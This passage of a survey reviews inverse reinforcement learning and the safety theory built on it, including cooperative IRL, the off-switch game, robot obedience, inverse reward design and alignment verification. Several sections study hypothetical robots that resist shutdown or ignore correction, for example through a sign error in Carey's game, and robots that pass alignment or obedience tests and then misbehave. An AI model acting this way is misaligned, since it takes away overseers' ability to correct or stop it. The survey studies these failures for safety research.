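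With 16 or more demonstrations of eight steps each, the Gaussian process learned rewards whose best policies did as well as those of the true reward. The linear maximum-entropy method improved with more data but still did worse in tests with up to 128 demonstrations. Levine and colleagues say they deliberately chose tasks that are hard for linear methods, and would expect the two methods to perform similarly if the reward were linear in the features. In *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (2012), the linear method needed fewer examples when the reward was linear in the available features.

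The extra flexibility makes the computation harder. Each update inverts a matrix, which takes time proportional to the cube of the number of reference states. The problem is also no longer convex, so the search can stop at a poor solution. The method drops the assumption that the reward is linear, but it still needs the features to be known and the list of them to be complete.

### Reward networks

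Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the Gaussian process with a neural network. Neural-network costs were not new, since *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) traces them to 2010. What Wulfmeier and his colleagues showed is how easily a network fits into the maximum-entropy method. For a network with parameters θ, the learner changes θ in the direction

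Σₛ (d_E(s) − d_θ(s)) · ∂R_θ(s)/∂θ,

where d_E(s) counts the demonstrator's visits to state s and d_θ(s) counts the visits that the current reward predicts. The learner raises the reward where the demonstrator goes more often than predicted and lowers it elsewhere. For a linear reward, ∂R/∂w is φ(s), and the rule reduces to Ziebart and his colleagues'.

The Binaryworld test colours each cell of a grid red or blue at random. A cell's features are the nine colours in the 3-by-3 block around it, and its reward is positive if exactly four are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise. If the colours are equally likely and the rewards are +1 and −1, the best weighted sum of the nine features explains only 5.5% of the variance in the reward. With 128 demonstrations, the network reconstructed the reward accurately. The Gaussian process gave correct rewards for some combinations it had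 been trained on but wrong ones for new combinations. This is because its kernel favours similar rewards for similar cells, while changing one colour can reverse the reward.

On Objectworld, where smoothness is a better assumption, the network needed more demonstrations than the Gaussian process. It needed even more when Wulfmeier and colleagues gave it the raw map and had it learn the spatial features too. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* (Jin, Damianou and colleagues, 2015) stacked Gaussian processes so that the first layer learned features for the second. On Binaryworld, this helped most in new grids, where the single-layer version had done poorly.

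All these methods repeatedly solve a planning problem with known transition probabilities, which is impractical for a robot arm handling objects. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, removed that requirement. They kept the maximum-entropy model but wrote it with a cost c, which is a negative reward, as P(path) = exp(−c(path))/Z. The difficulty is Z, a total over all possible paths. They estimated it by averaging exp(−c(path))/q(path) over paths that the robot tries, where q is the probability of trying that path. The learner minimises

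(average cost of the demonstrations) + log(estimate of Z),

which lowers the cost of demonstrated paths and raises the cost of sampled ones. Between updates, the robot improves its policy against the current cost, so its next samples come from paths that the cost wrongly makes attractive.

A robot then learned to pour almonds into a cup from 25 to 30 human demonstrations. It succeeded in 84.7% of attempts with a neural-network cost function, and in none with a simpler cost function that was quadratic in the robot's state. Finn and colleagues point out that a quadratic cost function is linear if the squares and products of the state variables count as features. The experiment therefore shows that a weighted sum of those features was inadequate, but not whether an engineer could have found better ones.

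Without designed features, the network needed extra rules, so Finn and her colleagues penalised costs that changed abruptly over time and costs that failed to fall as a demonstration progressed. They also tried to learn a cost directly from camera pixels, but found the problem too underdetermined to solve.

### What an unrestricted reward matches

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, worked out what happens at the limit of this development, when the cost can be any function at all. Let ρ_π(s, a) be the discounted number of times that policy π takes action a in state s, and let ρ_E be the same for the expert. Apprenticeship learning looks for the policy that minimises

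max over c in C of Σ (ρ_π(s, a) − ρ_E(s, a)) c(s, a),

where C is the set of costs that the designer allows. If C contains the weighted sums w·φ(s, a) with weights of length at most 1, the maximum is the distance between the two lists of feature expectations. The policy that minimises it is the one Abbeel and Ng were looking for.

If C contains every function, the maximum is infinite unless ρ_π and ρ_E agree everywhere, because a cost function can assign an arbitrarily large cost to any state-action pair that the learner visits more often than the expert does. Ho and Ermon prove correspondingly that, in maximum-entropy IRL, inferring an unrestricted cost and then optimising it returns a policy with exactly the expert's visits. Only one policy has those visits, so the procedure reproduces the expert's behaviour.

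Copying an expert's demonstrations provides no guidance for situations the expert did not encounter. For example, a 128 by 128 grid with four actions has 65,536 state-action pairs. Twenty demonstrations of 100 steps cover at most 2,000 of them, so at least 96.9% never appear in the data. Ho and Ermon observe that exact matching would forbid the learner to visit those pairs merely because the data are limited.

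The practical algorithm therefore penalises differences in visits instead of forbidding them. It trains one network to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the expert's, and trains the policy to make the two harder to tell apart. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) restates the objective as a measure of distance between the two patterns of visits, minus a bonus for randomness. The distance is still smallest when the patterns are identical, so the objective does not itself encourage sensible behaviour in a new place. Any such encouragement comes from the networks, which tend to treat similar inputs similarly, and from the choice of inputs.

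A short feature list also generalizes from visited states to unvisited ones, and this can go wrong, as it did with the smooth kernel on Binaryworld, but a designer can at least read the list and object to it.

### What behaviour leaves open

Even unlimited demonstrations don't identify an unrestricted reward. Choose any function Φ of the state and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole path the additions cancel,

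Σₜ γ^t (γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)) = −Φ(s₀),

leaving a constant that depends only on the starting state. This change, called potential shaping, alters the reward at every step without altering which policy is better than which.

Suppose Φ is 1,000 in a café and 0 elsewhere, and γ is 0.9. A person gets an extra reward of 900 for entering the café and loses 1,000 for leaving. If they leave one step later, the loss is discounted to 900, which cancels the gain. But if a robot uses this reward with a discount factor of 0.8, the loss is discounted to 800. Each one-step visit then gives the robot a net reward of 100, so it will go out of its way to visit the café.

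Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, determine exactly how much ambiguity there is. They allow the reward to depend on the state, the action and the next state, which adds a second source of ambiguity. If an action leads to two states with equal probability, adding 1,000 to the reward for reaching one and subtracting 1,000 from the reward for reaching the other leaves the average unchanged. Potential shaping and this redistribution are the only sources of ambiguity under two standard models of a demonstrator who sometimes errs, the maximum-entropy model and Boltzmann rationality. In Boltzmann rationality, a person takes an action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the best return achievable after it and β is a constant.

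This ambiguity is harmless in the environment where the learner observed the behaviour, because the remaining rewards all rank every policy in the same order. If the demonstrator is perfectly optimal, however, the remaining rewards agree on the best policies but generally disagree on how to rank the rest.

The guarantee no longer holds when the environment changes. If the two places in the example above have probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 instead, the redistribution adds 20 to the action's average reward, and a larger redistribution would add more. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between rewards on a scale from 0, when they rank policies the same way, to 1, when they are opposites. They prove that after any change in the transition probabilities, however small, rewards consistent with the behaviour can be a distance of 1 apart. The same holds for any change in the discount factor, if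 actions have some effect on what happens next. These worst-case results show that the data don't rule out such rewards, but not how often a particular algorithm would choose one.

The learner must also assume how people's behaviour depends on their reward, and no simple model is right. Skalse and Abate find that a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality still recovers the right ranking of policies if it has the wrong value for the rationality parameter β, but not if it is wrong about the demonstrator in any other way. If we only need the right optimal policy, the learner can be used with any demonstrator who sometimes tries every action and takes the best ones most often. A learner that assumes the demonstrator is perfectly optimal is not robust to any deviation from optimality. Even a slight error in the assumed discount factor or transition probabilities can cause a very large error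 in the inferred reward.

Skalse and Abate prove that for any continuous model of the demonstrator, an arbitrarily small error in the observed policy can lead to a badly wrong inferred reward. This result is weaker than it looks because the proof uses rewards very close to zero, under which the demonstrator hardly cares what happens. Skalse and Abate consider such rewards unlikely and suggest excluding them by setting a minimum size.

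### Whether a linear class removes the ambiguity

A short list of known features rules out most of these alternatives. If no feature records entering or leaving the café, no choice of weights can produce the café bonus. The designer excluded the bonus by choosing the list; the demonstrations could not exclude it, because they are equally probable with and without it. This choice is legitimate if the designer knows that people aren't rewarded for entering cafés, and most of us would say the designer does know this. If the designer picked the features because they were easy to compute, the ambiguity remains but is hidden.

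Testing a learned reward in a new environment can show whether it captures the demonstrator's goals or only fits the demonstrated behaviour. Levine and colleagues did this on a highway where the demonstrator drove as fast as possible but slowed down near police cars. With on-off features, earlier methods drove nearly as well as Levine's Gaussian process method on the highways where they had learned, but fell far behind on new random highways. Their performance on the original highways gave little sign that their rewards only fitted the behaviour.

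Restricting rewards to a linear class also doesn't protect against a wrong model of the person. Suppose someone prefers one unit of feature A now to one unit of feature B ten steps later. If their discount factor is 0.9, then A's weight is at least 0.35 times B's. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.99 will infer that A's weight is at least 0.90 times B's, even if both features are correct.

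### The reply from imitation

None of this matters for many purposes. Ho and Ermon ask why anyone should learn a cost function when the goal is to act like the expert, and Skalse and Abate agree that an imitator doesn't need the demonstrator's true preferences. Abbeel and Ng's earlier guarantee of a good return doesn't require finding the right weights either. This is a good argument for a system that will operate under the same conditions as its demonstrations.

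When Finn and colleagues moved the cup and reused the cost their pouring robot had already learned, the robot succeeded in 34% of attempts. It succeeded in 84.7% when they reran the whole procedure for each new cup position, using the old demonstrations and fresh practice. They concluded that one can keep the policy and discard the cost. That works for pouring almonds because the robot can practise and a spill does little harm. But a system that must judge actions before anyone tries them needs the learned cost.

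## Safety theory built on linear rewards, 2016 to 2021

Starting in 2016, researchers, mostly at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that a machine can be safer if it is uncertain about the reward it has learned, because it then has a reason to watch people, ask them what they want and accept correction. They proved versions of this claim in several simplified settings. Some of the proofs require the reward to be linear in known features, but others don't involve features.

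A proof that doesn't use features still needs an assumption similar to completeness, namely that the true reward is in the robot's set of candidate rewards. Bayes' rule multiplies each candidate's prior probability by how well it predicts what people do, so no evidence can raise the probability of a reward outside the set.

### Learning as a game between a human and a robot

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) described the problem as a game in which a human and a robot share one reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). The reward depends on the state s, the human's action a_H, the robot's action a_R and a parameter θ that only the human knows. θ could be a list of weights, a goal or a whole table of rewards. The robot starts with a prior over θ and updates it as it watches the human act.

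Theorem 1 shows that this game reduces to a problem with a single decision maker, whose hidden states are pairs of a world state and a value of the reward parameter θ. The players therefore lose nothing by using policies that depend only on the current state and the robot's current belief about θ, whereas in other games where two players see different things, the best policy for each may depend on everything that player has seen. The theorem's proof relies on θ being the human's only private information, so it holds for any parametrised reward, linear or not.

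Linearity matters when the human acts first and the robot then acts alone. By Theorem 2, the robot should act as though θ equalled the mean of its belief. This is right when the reward is a weighted sum of features, because E[w·φ] = E[w]·φ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state the theorem for every game of this kind, but it can fail when the reward isn't linear in θ. Suppose a person wants tea at either 5 or 65 degrees, with equal probability, and the reward is 1 for the right temperature and 0 for any other. The mean is 35 degrees, so a robot following the theorem would serve lukewarm tea and get no reward. It should instead average each option's reward over the possible values of θ, which gives hot tea a score of one half. That rule works for any reward, but the robot has to keep track of every possible value instead of one list of weights.

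Under Theorem 3, there are games in which a human teaching a robot does better by not demonstrating like an expert. In the example that proves it, the human can make two items of office supplies, and the robot can then make either 50 paperclips and 50 staples or 90 of one kind. The reward for p paperclips and q staples is θp + (1 − θ)q. If θ = 0.49, the human slightly prefers staples, and making two of them earns 1.02, but the robot then makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. Making one of each earns the human only 1, but the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50. The two totals are equal when 92(1 − θ) = 51, and by symmetry one of each is the better lesson whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92. A demonstrator who ignored the robot would choose it only at θ = 1/2. One example is enough to prove that such games exist, so using a linear reward in it does not weaken the theorem.

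The paper's practical algorithm does depend on linearity. It picks the demonstration τ that maximises

w·φ(τ) − η‖φ_w − φ(τ)‖²,

where φ_w is the list of feature counts the robot would expect from someone with weights w, and η sets how much teaching matters compared with immediate reward. This uses the fact that policies with the same feature expectations have the same value, which holds only for linear rewards. In a grid world with 3 or 10 features that both players knew, and 500 random lists of weights, a maximum-entropy learner inferred better rewards from these demonstrations than from expert ones.

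Later researchers solved games of this kind without a short feature list. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant that helps to build houses in a Minecraft-like world with more than 10^400 possible goals. A simulated human took 200 actions alone and 158 with the assistant, and the pair completed more of the house than the human did alone. The reward for each step is the drop in the number of block placements or removals still needed to reach the human's goal. That number is a sum over the grid's 1,100 cells, so one could still write the reward as a weighted sum of 11,000 indicators, one for each cell and block type. Learning was possible because the goals came from a known collection of houses, which supplied a prior.

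*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) allows any bounded reward on a finite set of preferences. Its algorithms reach, in the long run, at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the reward of the best pair of policies, and no efficient algorithm can guarantee more unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false. In place of the features used in other work, the paper assumes that the assistant learns the actual reward after every round, and it lets the running time grow with the number of possible preferences.

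### The off switch

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot can immediately take an action worth U to the human, switch itself off and earn 0, or announce the action and wait while the human decides. A rational human allows the action only when U is at least 0, so waiting earns the average of max(U, 0).

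Suppose the robot believes that U is 10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once earns 4 on average and switching off earns 0, but waiting earns 8 on average, because the human blocks the action when U is −20. If the human is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to both U > 0 and U < 0 (Theorem 1).

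In this argument, U is a single number with a probability distribution. The proof uses no features and does not depend on where the distribution comes from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also treats utility as a random variable.

But a real robot has to get its distribution from somewhere, and features return at that point. Theorem 2 covers a human who sometimes errs. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting is

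σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, π′ is its slope, and C is the event that the human overrides the robot's best guess. The gain shrinks as σ² falls. If the robot computes U as w·φ and has independent normal beliefs about its weights, with variances σᵢ², then

σ² = Σᵢ φᵢ² σᵢ².

A missing feature adds nothing to this sum. So a robot that has learned the weights of the features on its list almost exactly is almost certain of U, however much the action affects something that isn't on the list. If it is certain that U = 4 and expects the human to press the switch by mistake 1% of the time, waiting is worth 3.96, so it acts at once. The theorem is still true, but the robot no longer has the uncertainty that made it defer.

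*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a game in which a programming mistake causes this. The robot chooses between an action worth 1 and an action worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the second action is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, the robot's code has the wrong sign and computes 2 + 52θ, which is greater than 1 for both values of θ. The robot then takes the second action whatever the human recommends, and ignores an instruction to shut down afterwards. This produces the −50 outcome in 5% of games, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5. Since the payoff is never more than 2, the expected payoff is negative whatever strategy the human uses.

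Carey's reward is linear in θ, but the robot computes one feature as +52 when its true value is −52. The assumptions of linearity and completeness both hold, but the assumption that the robot knows its features fails. Hard-coding obedience to the shutdown instruction raises the average the human can attain to 0.9, but the loss returns if the robot can avoid states where the instruction is available. Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism should depend on one small, verified module rather than the whole reward model, and thinks such a system could exist within cooperative IRL.

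A correct reward model doesn't guarantee that an AI will accept correction either. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the robot has information the human lacks, and under optimal play it sometimes avoids shutdown even when the human is perfectly rational. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function, linear or not, can meet a standard list of five conditions for accepting correction across a broad class of environments. It proposes keeping several rewards separate and ranking them, so that the task reward counts only after the safety rewards have excluded unsafe actions.

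### Obedience and missing features

The off-switch game does not model how the robot learns. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models this with a repeated game. In each round, a human orders an action, and the robot infers the human's weights w from all the orders so far and decides whether to comply. The reward is w·φ, where φ is the vector of features. The human gives each order with probability proportional to exp(w·φ/β), so the human makes more mistakes when β is larger. Obedience is the probability that the robot follows the order. The autonomy advantage is how much more reward the robot earns on average than a robot that always obeys.

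Theorem 1 says that the best robot acts on the mean of its belief about the weights, and that its advantage is never negative. The first part relies on linearity. Given the history of orders h,

E[w·φ(a) | h] = E[w | h]·φ(a),

so the robot can replace its whole belief with one list of weights. The second part needs no linearity. Obeying is one of the options open to the robot, so a robot that picks the action with the highest expected reward can't do worse on average than one that obeys, whatever the form of the reward. The proof does require the robot's beliefs to be right, which means that the true reward is among its candidates.

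A linear reward also limits which orders the robot will follow. Milli and colleagues give an example with three actions whose features are (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). No weights make the middle action strictly better than both others, so the robot refuses it. Similarly, if a driver wants to go at half speed and the robot's only feature is speed, the robot treats every order to drive at half speed as a mistake. The list of features could be complete in this case, and the robot would disobey only because its reward is linear in speed.

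To study a robot with the wrong list of features, the researchers simulated 10 actions and 10 relevant features, with β = 2. The robot's list either left out some relevant features or included irrelevant ones. The researchers drew the true weights and the actions' feature values from standard normal distributions. The robot used the weights that made the past orders most probable.

When features were missing from its list, the robot was less obedient than with the right list. Its advantage could turn negative, meaning people would have been better off with a robot that always obeyed. When the list had extra features, the robot was more obedient than with the right list, and its advantage stayed positive and still converged to the maximum. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err towards including too many features.

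Geometry helps explain why extra features let the robot make sense of more human orders. With one feature, only the actions with the highest and lowest values of that feature can be best under any weight, so the robot can't explain the other eight of the ten possible orders. With nine or more features, ten randomly drawn actions are all corners of the shape they span, so every order is best under some weights.

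The same fact underlies their test for a missing feature:

1. Obey the first ten orders without exception.
2. For each of those orders, fit weights to that order alone and check whether the robot would then have chosen the same action.
3. If the share of matches is well below one, assume that a feature is missing and keep obeying.
4. Otherwise, start acting on the inferred weights.

In the simulations, this robot did better than the original when features were missing and just as well when none were. But the geometry also shows that a robot with nine of the ten features can explain any single order among ten actions, so it always passes the test and goes on to act without the tenth feature. The test detects feature lists that are short relative to the number of actions, so it can miss a longer list that is still incomplete.

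Carey found another way for a robot to pass the test. Suppose the robot represents a good action, such as shutting down, and a bad one as the same action. The human always orders the good one, and the robot predicts every order perfectly. After the trial period, it performs the bad one forever.

The paper shows that a robot acts the same way whatever value of β it assumes, provided it ignores its prior and picks the weights under which the past orders are most probable. The orders' probabilities depend only on w/β, so a wrong β multiplies all the weights by the same positive number and leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. This holds for any set of candidate rewards that includes every positive multiple of its members, such as the set of all weighted sums of the features.

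### Treating a written reward as evidence

Robot designers usually write a reward function by hand, and the robot maximises it as written. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that the robot should instead treat this proxy reward as evidence about what the designer wants. The designer tested the proxy reward only in certain training environments, so it shows only which behaviour the designer considered good there.

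Let v be the weights that the designer wrote and w the true ones. Let φ̄(v) be the average feature totals that the robot collects in training when it plans with v. The model assumes that designers tend to write proxies that lead to good behaviour in training:

P(v | w) ∝ exp(β w·φ̄(v)),

where β measures how good the designer is at this. Bayes' rule then gives the robot's belief about the true weights:

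P(w | v) ∝ P(w) exp(β w·φ̄(v)) / Z(w), with Z(w) = ∫ exp(β w·φ̄(u)) du.

Z(w) is a normalizing constant computed over all the proxies u that the designer could have written. It is hard to compute because each u requires solving a planning problem. The researchers approximated it by sampling proxies or by using the corresponding constant from maximum-entropy IRL.

By their Proposition 1, adding a constant list c to the features everywhere in training leaves this belief unchanged. The shift adds the same amount to every path's reward, so the robot's plans stay the same and each φ̄(u) becomes φ̄(u) + c. The numerator and every term in Z(w) gain the same factor, exp(β w·c), which cancels. This cancellation needs linearity. If the reward were the square of a feature, replacing φ with φ + c would add 2cφ + c², which differs between paths and doesn't cancel.

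The same cancellation explains how the method handles features that were absent from training. If the training environment contains no lava, the lava feature is zero in φ̄(u) for every u, so its weight drops out of both the numerator and Z(w). If the prior treats the weights as independent, the robot's belief about the lava weight does not change, even if the designer gave lava a weight of zero.

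If the robot plans for the highest average reward, it ignores its uncertainty about the weights, because under a linear reward this is the same as planning with the mean weights. If the prior for the lava weight is symmetric around zero, the robot treats lava as harmless. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), which combines proxies written for several environments, plans with the mean. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead drew samples of the weights from the robot's belief and planned for the worst of them. Adding a constant to the features changes the worst-case plan but not the belief, so this method needs a reference point. The average features from training worked best as that point.

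The researchers tested this in Lavaland, a grid world in which the designer forgets about lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They measured how often the robot entered a lava cell.

In the easy versions of the experiment, the robot had either a feature that indicated lava or two sensors that agreed in training but disagreed about lava. Robots that took the proxy reward literally often went into the lava, while robots using inverse reward design mostly avoided it. "Inverse Reward Design" calls these versions unrealistic because a designer who forgot about lava wouldn't have built a feature for it.

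The harder versions had no lava indicator. Each terrain produced 50 numbers from its own normal distribution, and the designer intended rewards of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one version, the designer fitted a linear reward to the raw numbers, using 1,000 examples of the three familiar terrains. The robot still avoided lava about as reliably as in the easy versions. Lava's numbers differed from those of the familiar terrains, and some of the rewards that fitted the training behaviour penalised this difference.

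In the other version, the designer trained a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, and assigned rewards to the labels. All the methods did much worse. When a map had many lava cells, the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one as a target. The labels are also a nonlinear function of the raw numbers, so the robot had to approximate a nonlinear reward with a linear one while also estimating its uncertainty about the reward.

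Inverse reward design can work without a feature named lava, but only if its features distinguish lava from other terrain and the true reward is roughly linear in them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that it would probably fail if the features were the red, green and blue values of each cell's colour. In their pictures, targets are yellow, grass is green and lava is red. Pure yellow is full red plus full green, so a weighted sum gives yellow the combined reward of red and green. If a target is worth 1 and grass −0.2, lava has to be worth 1.2, more than the target. Even when the features are good, the worst-case plan makes the robot avoid everything unfamiliar, including valuable things such as a pot of gold.

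The likelihood doesn't require a linear reward. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) replaced w·φ̄(v) with the average of an arbitrary true reward, and had the robot ask the designer to choose between proxies. In one experiment the proxies were linear in 20 features while the true reward was quadratic, with hundreds of interaction terms. A robot that considered quadratic rewards inferred the true one well, but one that assumed linearity became confident and then performed badly in new environments. In the off-switch game, the robot defers only because it is unsure, so this misplaced confidence would make it less likely to defer when it should.

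Even the successful robot used known features, because its designers had supplied the products. Mindermann and colleagues could plan with the mean of the belief only because all the candidate rewards, including the quadratic ones, were weighted sums of the same terms. The robot also couldn't learn the weight of any feature that was absent from training.

### Testing a finished robot

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) asked how a person could check whether a robot that has already learned is aligned. They wanted a test with a few questions that every aligned robot passes and every misaligned one fails. A robot counts as exactly aligned if its policy is optimal under the human's reward. They assumed the robot is rational, meaning it acts optimally for its own reward w′·φ.

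For every state, take an action a that is optimal under the human's reward and an action b that isn't. Let Φ(a) and Φ(b) be the expected discounted feature totals if the robot takes that action and then follows the human's optimal policy. The robot passes if

w′·(Φ(a) − Φ(b)) > 0

for every such pair. Each inequality keeps the weights on one side of a plane, which is a half-space, and the robot's weights must lie in all of them. For example, if a collects totals of (3, 1) and b collects (1, 2), the difference is (2, −1). A robot with weights (1, 1) scores 1 and passes. A robot with weights (1, 3) scores −1 and fails.

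Passing the test guarantees alignment because, under the robot's own reward, departing from the human's optimal actions is always worse. The human's optimal policy is therefore optimal for the robot too, and every policy that is optimal for the robot uses only actions that are optimal for the human. The strict inequality excludes a reward of zero everywhere, which Ng and Russell's conditions for a consistent reward allow.

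Theorem 1 covers four kinds of question that the tester might ask a robot with k features:

- For its weights w′. One question is enough.
- For its reward in particular states. At most k answers give a system of linear equations whose solution is w′.
- For its values, meaning the returns it expects from states and actions. Subtracting the discounted value of what follows leaves the reward, so at most k(d + 1) answers are enough, where d is the largest number of states that can follow an action. With ten features and d = 4, that is 50.
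- For its preferences between paths. Each answer defines a half-space, and a number of random comparisons that grows only logarithmically with the required accuracy is enough to approximate the test.

All of this assumes that the robot and the human use the same features. The tester can't interpret the weights w′ unless each one multiplies the same property for both of them. Asking for rewards instead of weights doesn't avoid the problem. If the robot's reward depends on a property outside the tester's list, the tester can still solve for weights from k answers whenever the equations are independent, but those weights describe a reward that the robot doesn't have. A robot can then pass the test and behave badly wherever the unlisted property matters.

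Brown and colleagues call linearity in known features their biggest assumption. They argue that the features can be complicated functions learned by a neural network, that robots can sometimes detect when their features don't explain what people do and request to be taught a new one, and that a test built on imperfect features might still be useful. In a driving simulator with an artificial human whose reward was known, the best tests classified robots with 100% accuracy, and one of them used only six questions. Accuracy was 72% in a pilot study with real people's preferences. The drop could come from missing features, a nonlinear reward or inconsistent answers, and the pilot doesn't separate these causes.

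Their Theorem 2 needs neither linearity nor features, but it requires a much more powerful tester, who knows the human's reward in every state and can build any environment. The tester scales that reward to run from 0 in the worst state to 1 in the best, then builds two environments. In both, the robot can stay put in each of the other states or accept a gamble that leads to the best state with probability p and to the worst otherwise. In the first environment, p is slightly below the human's scaled reward for that state, so an aligned robot should stay. In the second, p is slightly above it, so the robot should gamble. A robot that chooses correctly in every state of both environments has nearly the same scaled reward as the human. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and a permitted loss of 1 out of a possible 100, p has to be within 0.005 of the human's scaled reward.

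This counts as two queries in the theorem, but the answer to each one is a complete policy. On a grid of 128 by 128 cells, the tester would have to inspect 16,382 choices in each environment. The test also assumes that the human and the robot have the same states. If the robot's reward depends on something missing from the tester's states, the tester can't build a gamble to reveal it.

### Which results need which claim

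In the table, a result that doesn't use features counts as needing completeness if the true reward must be among the candidates, or if the states must include everything the reward depends on.

| Result | Linear reward | Known features | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-switch game: waiting is never worse if the human is rational | No | No | No |
| Off-switch game: waiting is strictly better | No | No | Only enough that the robot thinks the action might be harmful |
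| Cooperative IRL: policies need only the state and the robot's belief | No | No | Yes |
| Obedience: the best robot never does worse on average than an obedient one | No | No | Yes |
| Inverse reward design: inferring the true reward from a proxy | No | No | Yes |
| Alignment verification: test with two built environments | No | No | Yes |
| Inverse reward design: shifting the features changes nothing | Yes | Yes | No |
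| Obedience: test for a missing feature | Yes | Yes | No, since this is what it checks |
| Cooperative IRL and obedience: acting on the mean weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cooperative IRL: algorithm for instructive demonstrations | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alignment verification: half-space test | Yes | Yes, and shared with the robot | Yes |

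## When the learner's features are not the human's, 2011 to 2022

Brown and colleagues' half-space test for alignment works only if the robot and the person use the same features. People care about things like whether a friend is happy, but a robot with different sensors and a different model of the world may have no feature that corresponds to happiness. A robot that can't compute the person's features can't use the weights on them, even if those weights are correct.

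### Carrying a goal into a new model of the world

A mismatch in features can arise within a single agent when it changes its model of the world. Suppose an engineer gives an agent the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its goal refers to things that the new model may not contain. De Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, where an ontology is the agent's model of what exists.

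De Blanc proposed resolving the crisis with a map from the new model to the old one. Both models have a finite number of states, and they share the same actions and sensor readings. For each new state s, the map gives a probability φᵢ(s) that s corresponds to old state i. If U(i) is the utility of old state i, meaning how good it is for the agent's goal, then the utility of the new state is

U_new(s) = Σᵢ φᵢ(s) U(i).

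The utility of a new state is again a weighted sum of features. The features are the state's probabilities of matching each old state, and the weights are the old utilities.

To find the map, the method also builds a second map, from the old model to the new, and adjusts both until they are as close as possible to a relabelling of states. If we translate a new state into the old model, predict the result of an action there and translate the result back, the answer should agree with the new model's prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and matching states should lead to the same predicted sensor readings. The method adds up the disagreements, using a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions, and searches for the maps with the smallest total.

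In the test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The best map from ten runs of the search matched the end cells of the new corridor, and the cells next to them, with their counterparts in the old one. It split the new middle cell almost evenly between the two old inner cells, with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496. Under this map the agent still wants to stand at the right end, which is the intuitive answer.

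Other goals translate less well. If the agent had wanted the third of the four cells, the map would give the new fourth cell a utility of 1 and the new third cell 0.496, so the agent would head for the cell next to the right end. That is correct if the designer chose the old cell because it was one step from the right end, but wrong if the designer chose it because it was two steps from the left. Both descriptions fit the same cell in the old model, so comparing the structure of the models can't show which one the designer meant. The new middle cell also gets roughly the average of its neighbours' utilities whatever the old goal was, so no old goal can translate into preferring that cell to all others.

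De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is too slow for large models. It also requires an initial model that programmers understand, since they have to assign its utilities by hand. Defining the goal in terms of sensor readings would avoid the crisis, since these stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about the world, and an agent with such a goal may manipulate the signal instead of improving the world.

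A better objection is that no general rule for matching models should decide how values carry over from an old model to a new one. People revise their picture of the world all the time, and they have preferences about what should happen to their values when they do. Someone who promised a favour to a ghost and then stops believing in ghosts may decide that the promise lapses, or that it was really a promise to the dead person's family. On this view, a machine should learn people's old utilities and also which revisions they would endorse.

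### The pointers problem

Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, considers the same mismatch between a person and an AI. To isolate the difficulty, he supposes that the person is an ideal reasoner with a consistent utility function and a causal model of the world. Most variables in that model are latent, meaning that the person infers them without observing them directly. Trees and other people's happiness are latent, but the light reaching the person's eyes is not. The person's utility depends mostly on the true values of latent variables, not on the person's estimates of them. For example, someone may want a friend who disappeared ten years ago to be living happily, even if they never find out whether the friend is.

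An AI might try to learn such values by showing a person pictures of possible worlds and asking for a ranking. In one world, there is a genocide in an obscure country. If the pictures don't show it, the person ranks that world as high as a peaceful one. If the pictures include news reports of mass graves, the person ranks it low, and the AI may conclude that people want genocides kept out of the news. Asking the person to rank the AI's actions instead works only if the person can predict their effects. Watching the person's behaviour doesn't show how much they value the happiness of strangers whom their choices never affect.

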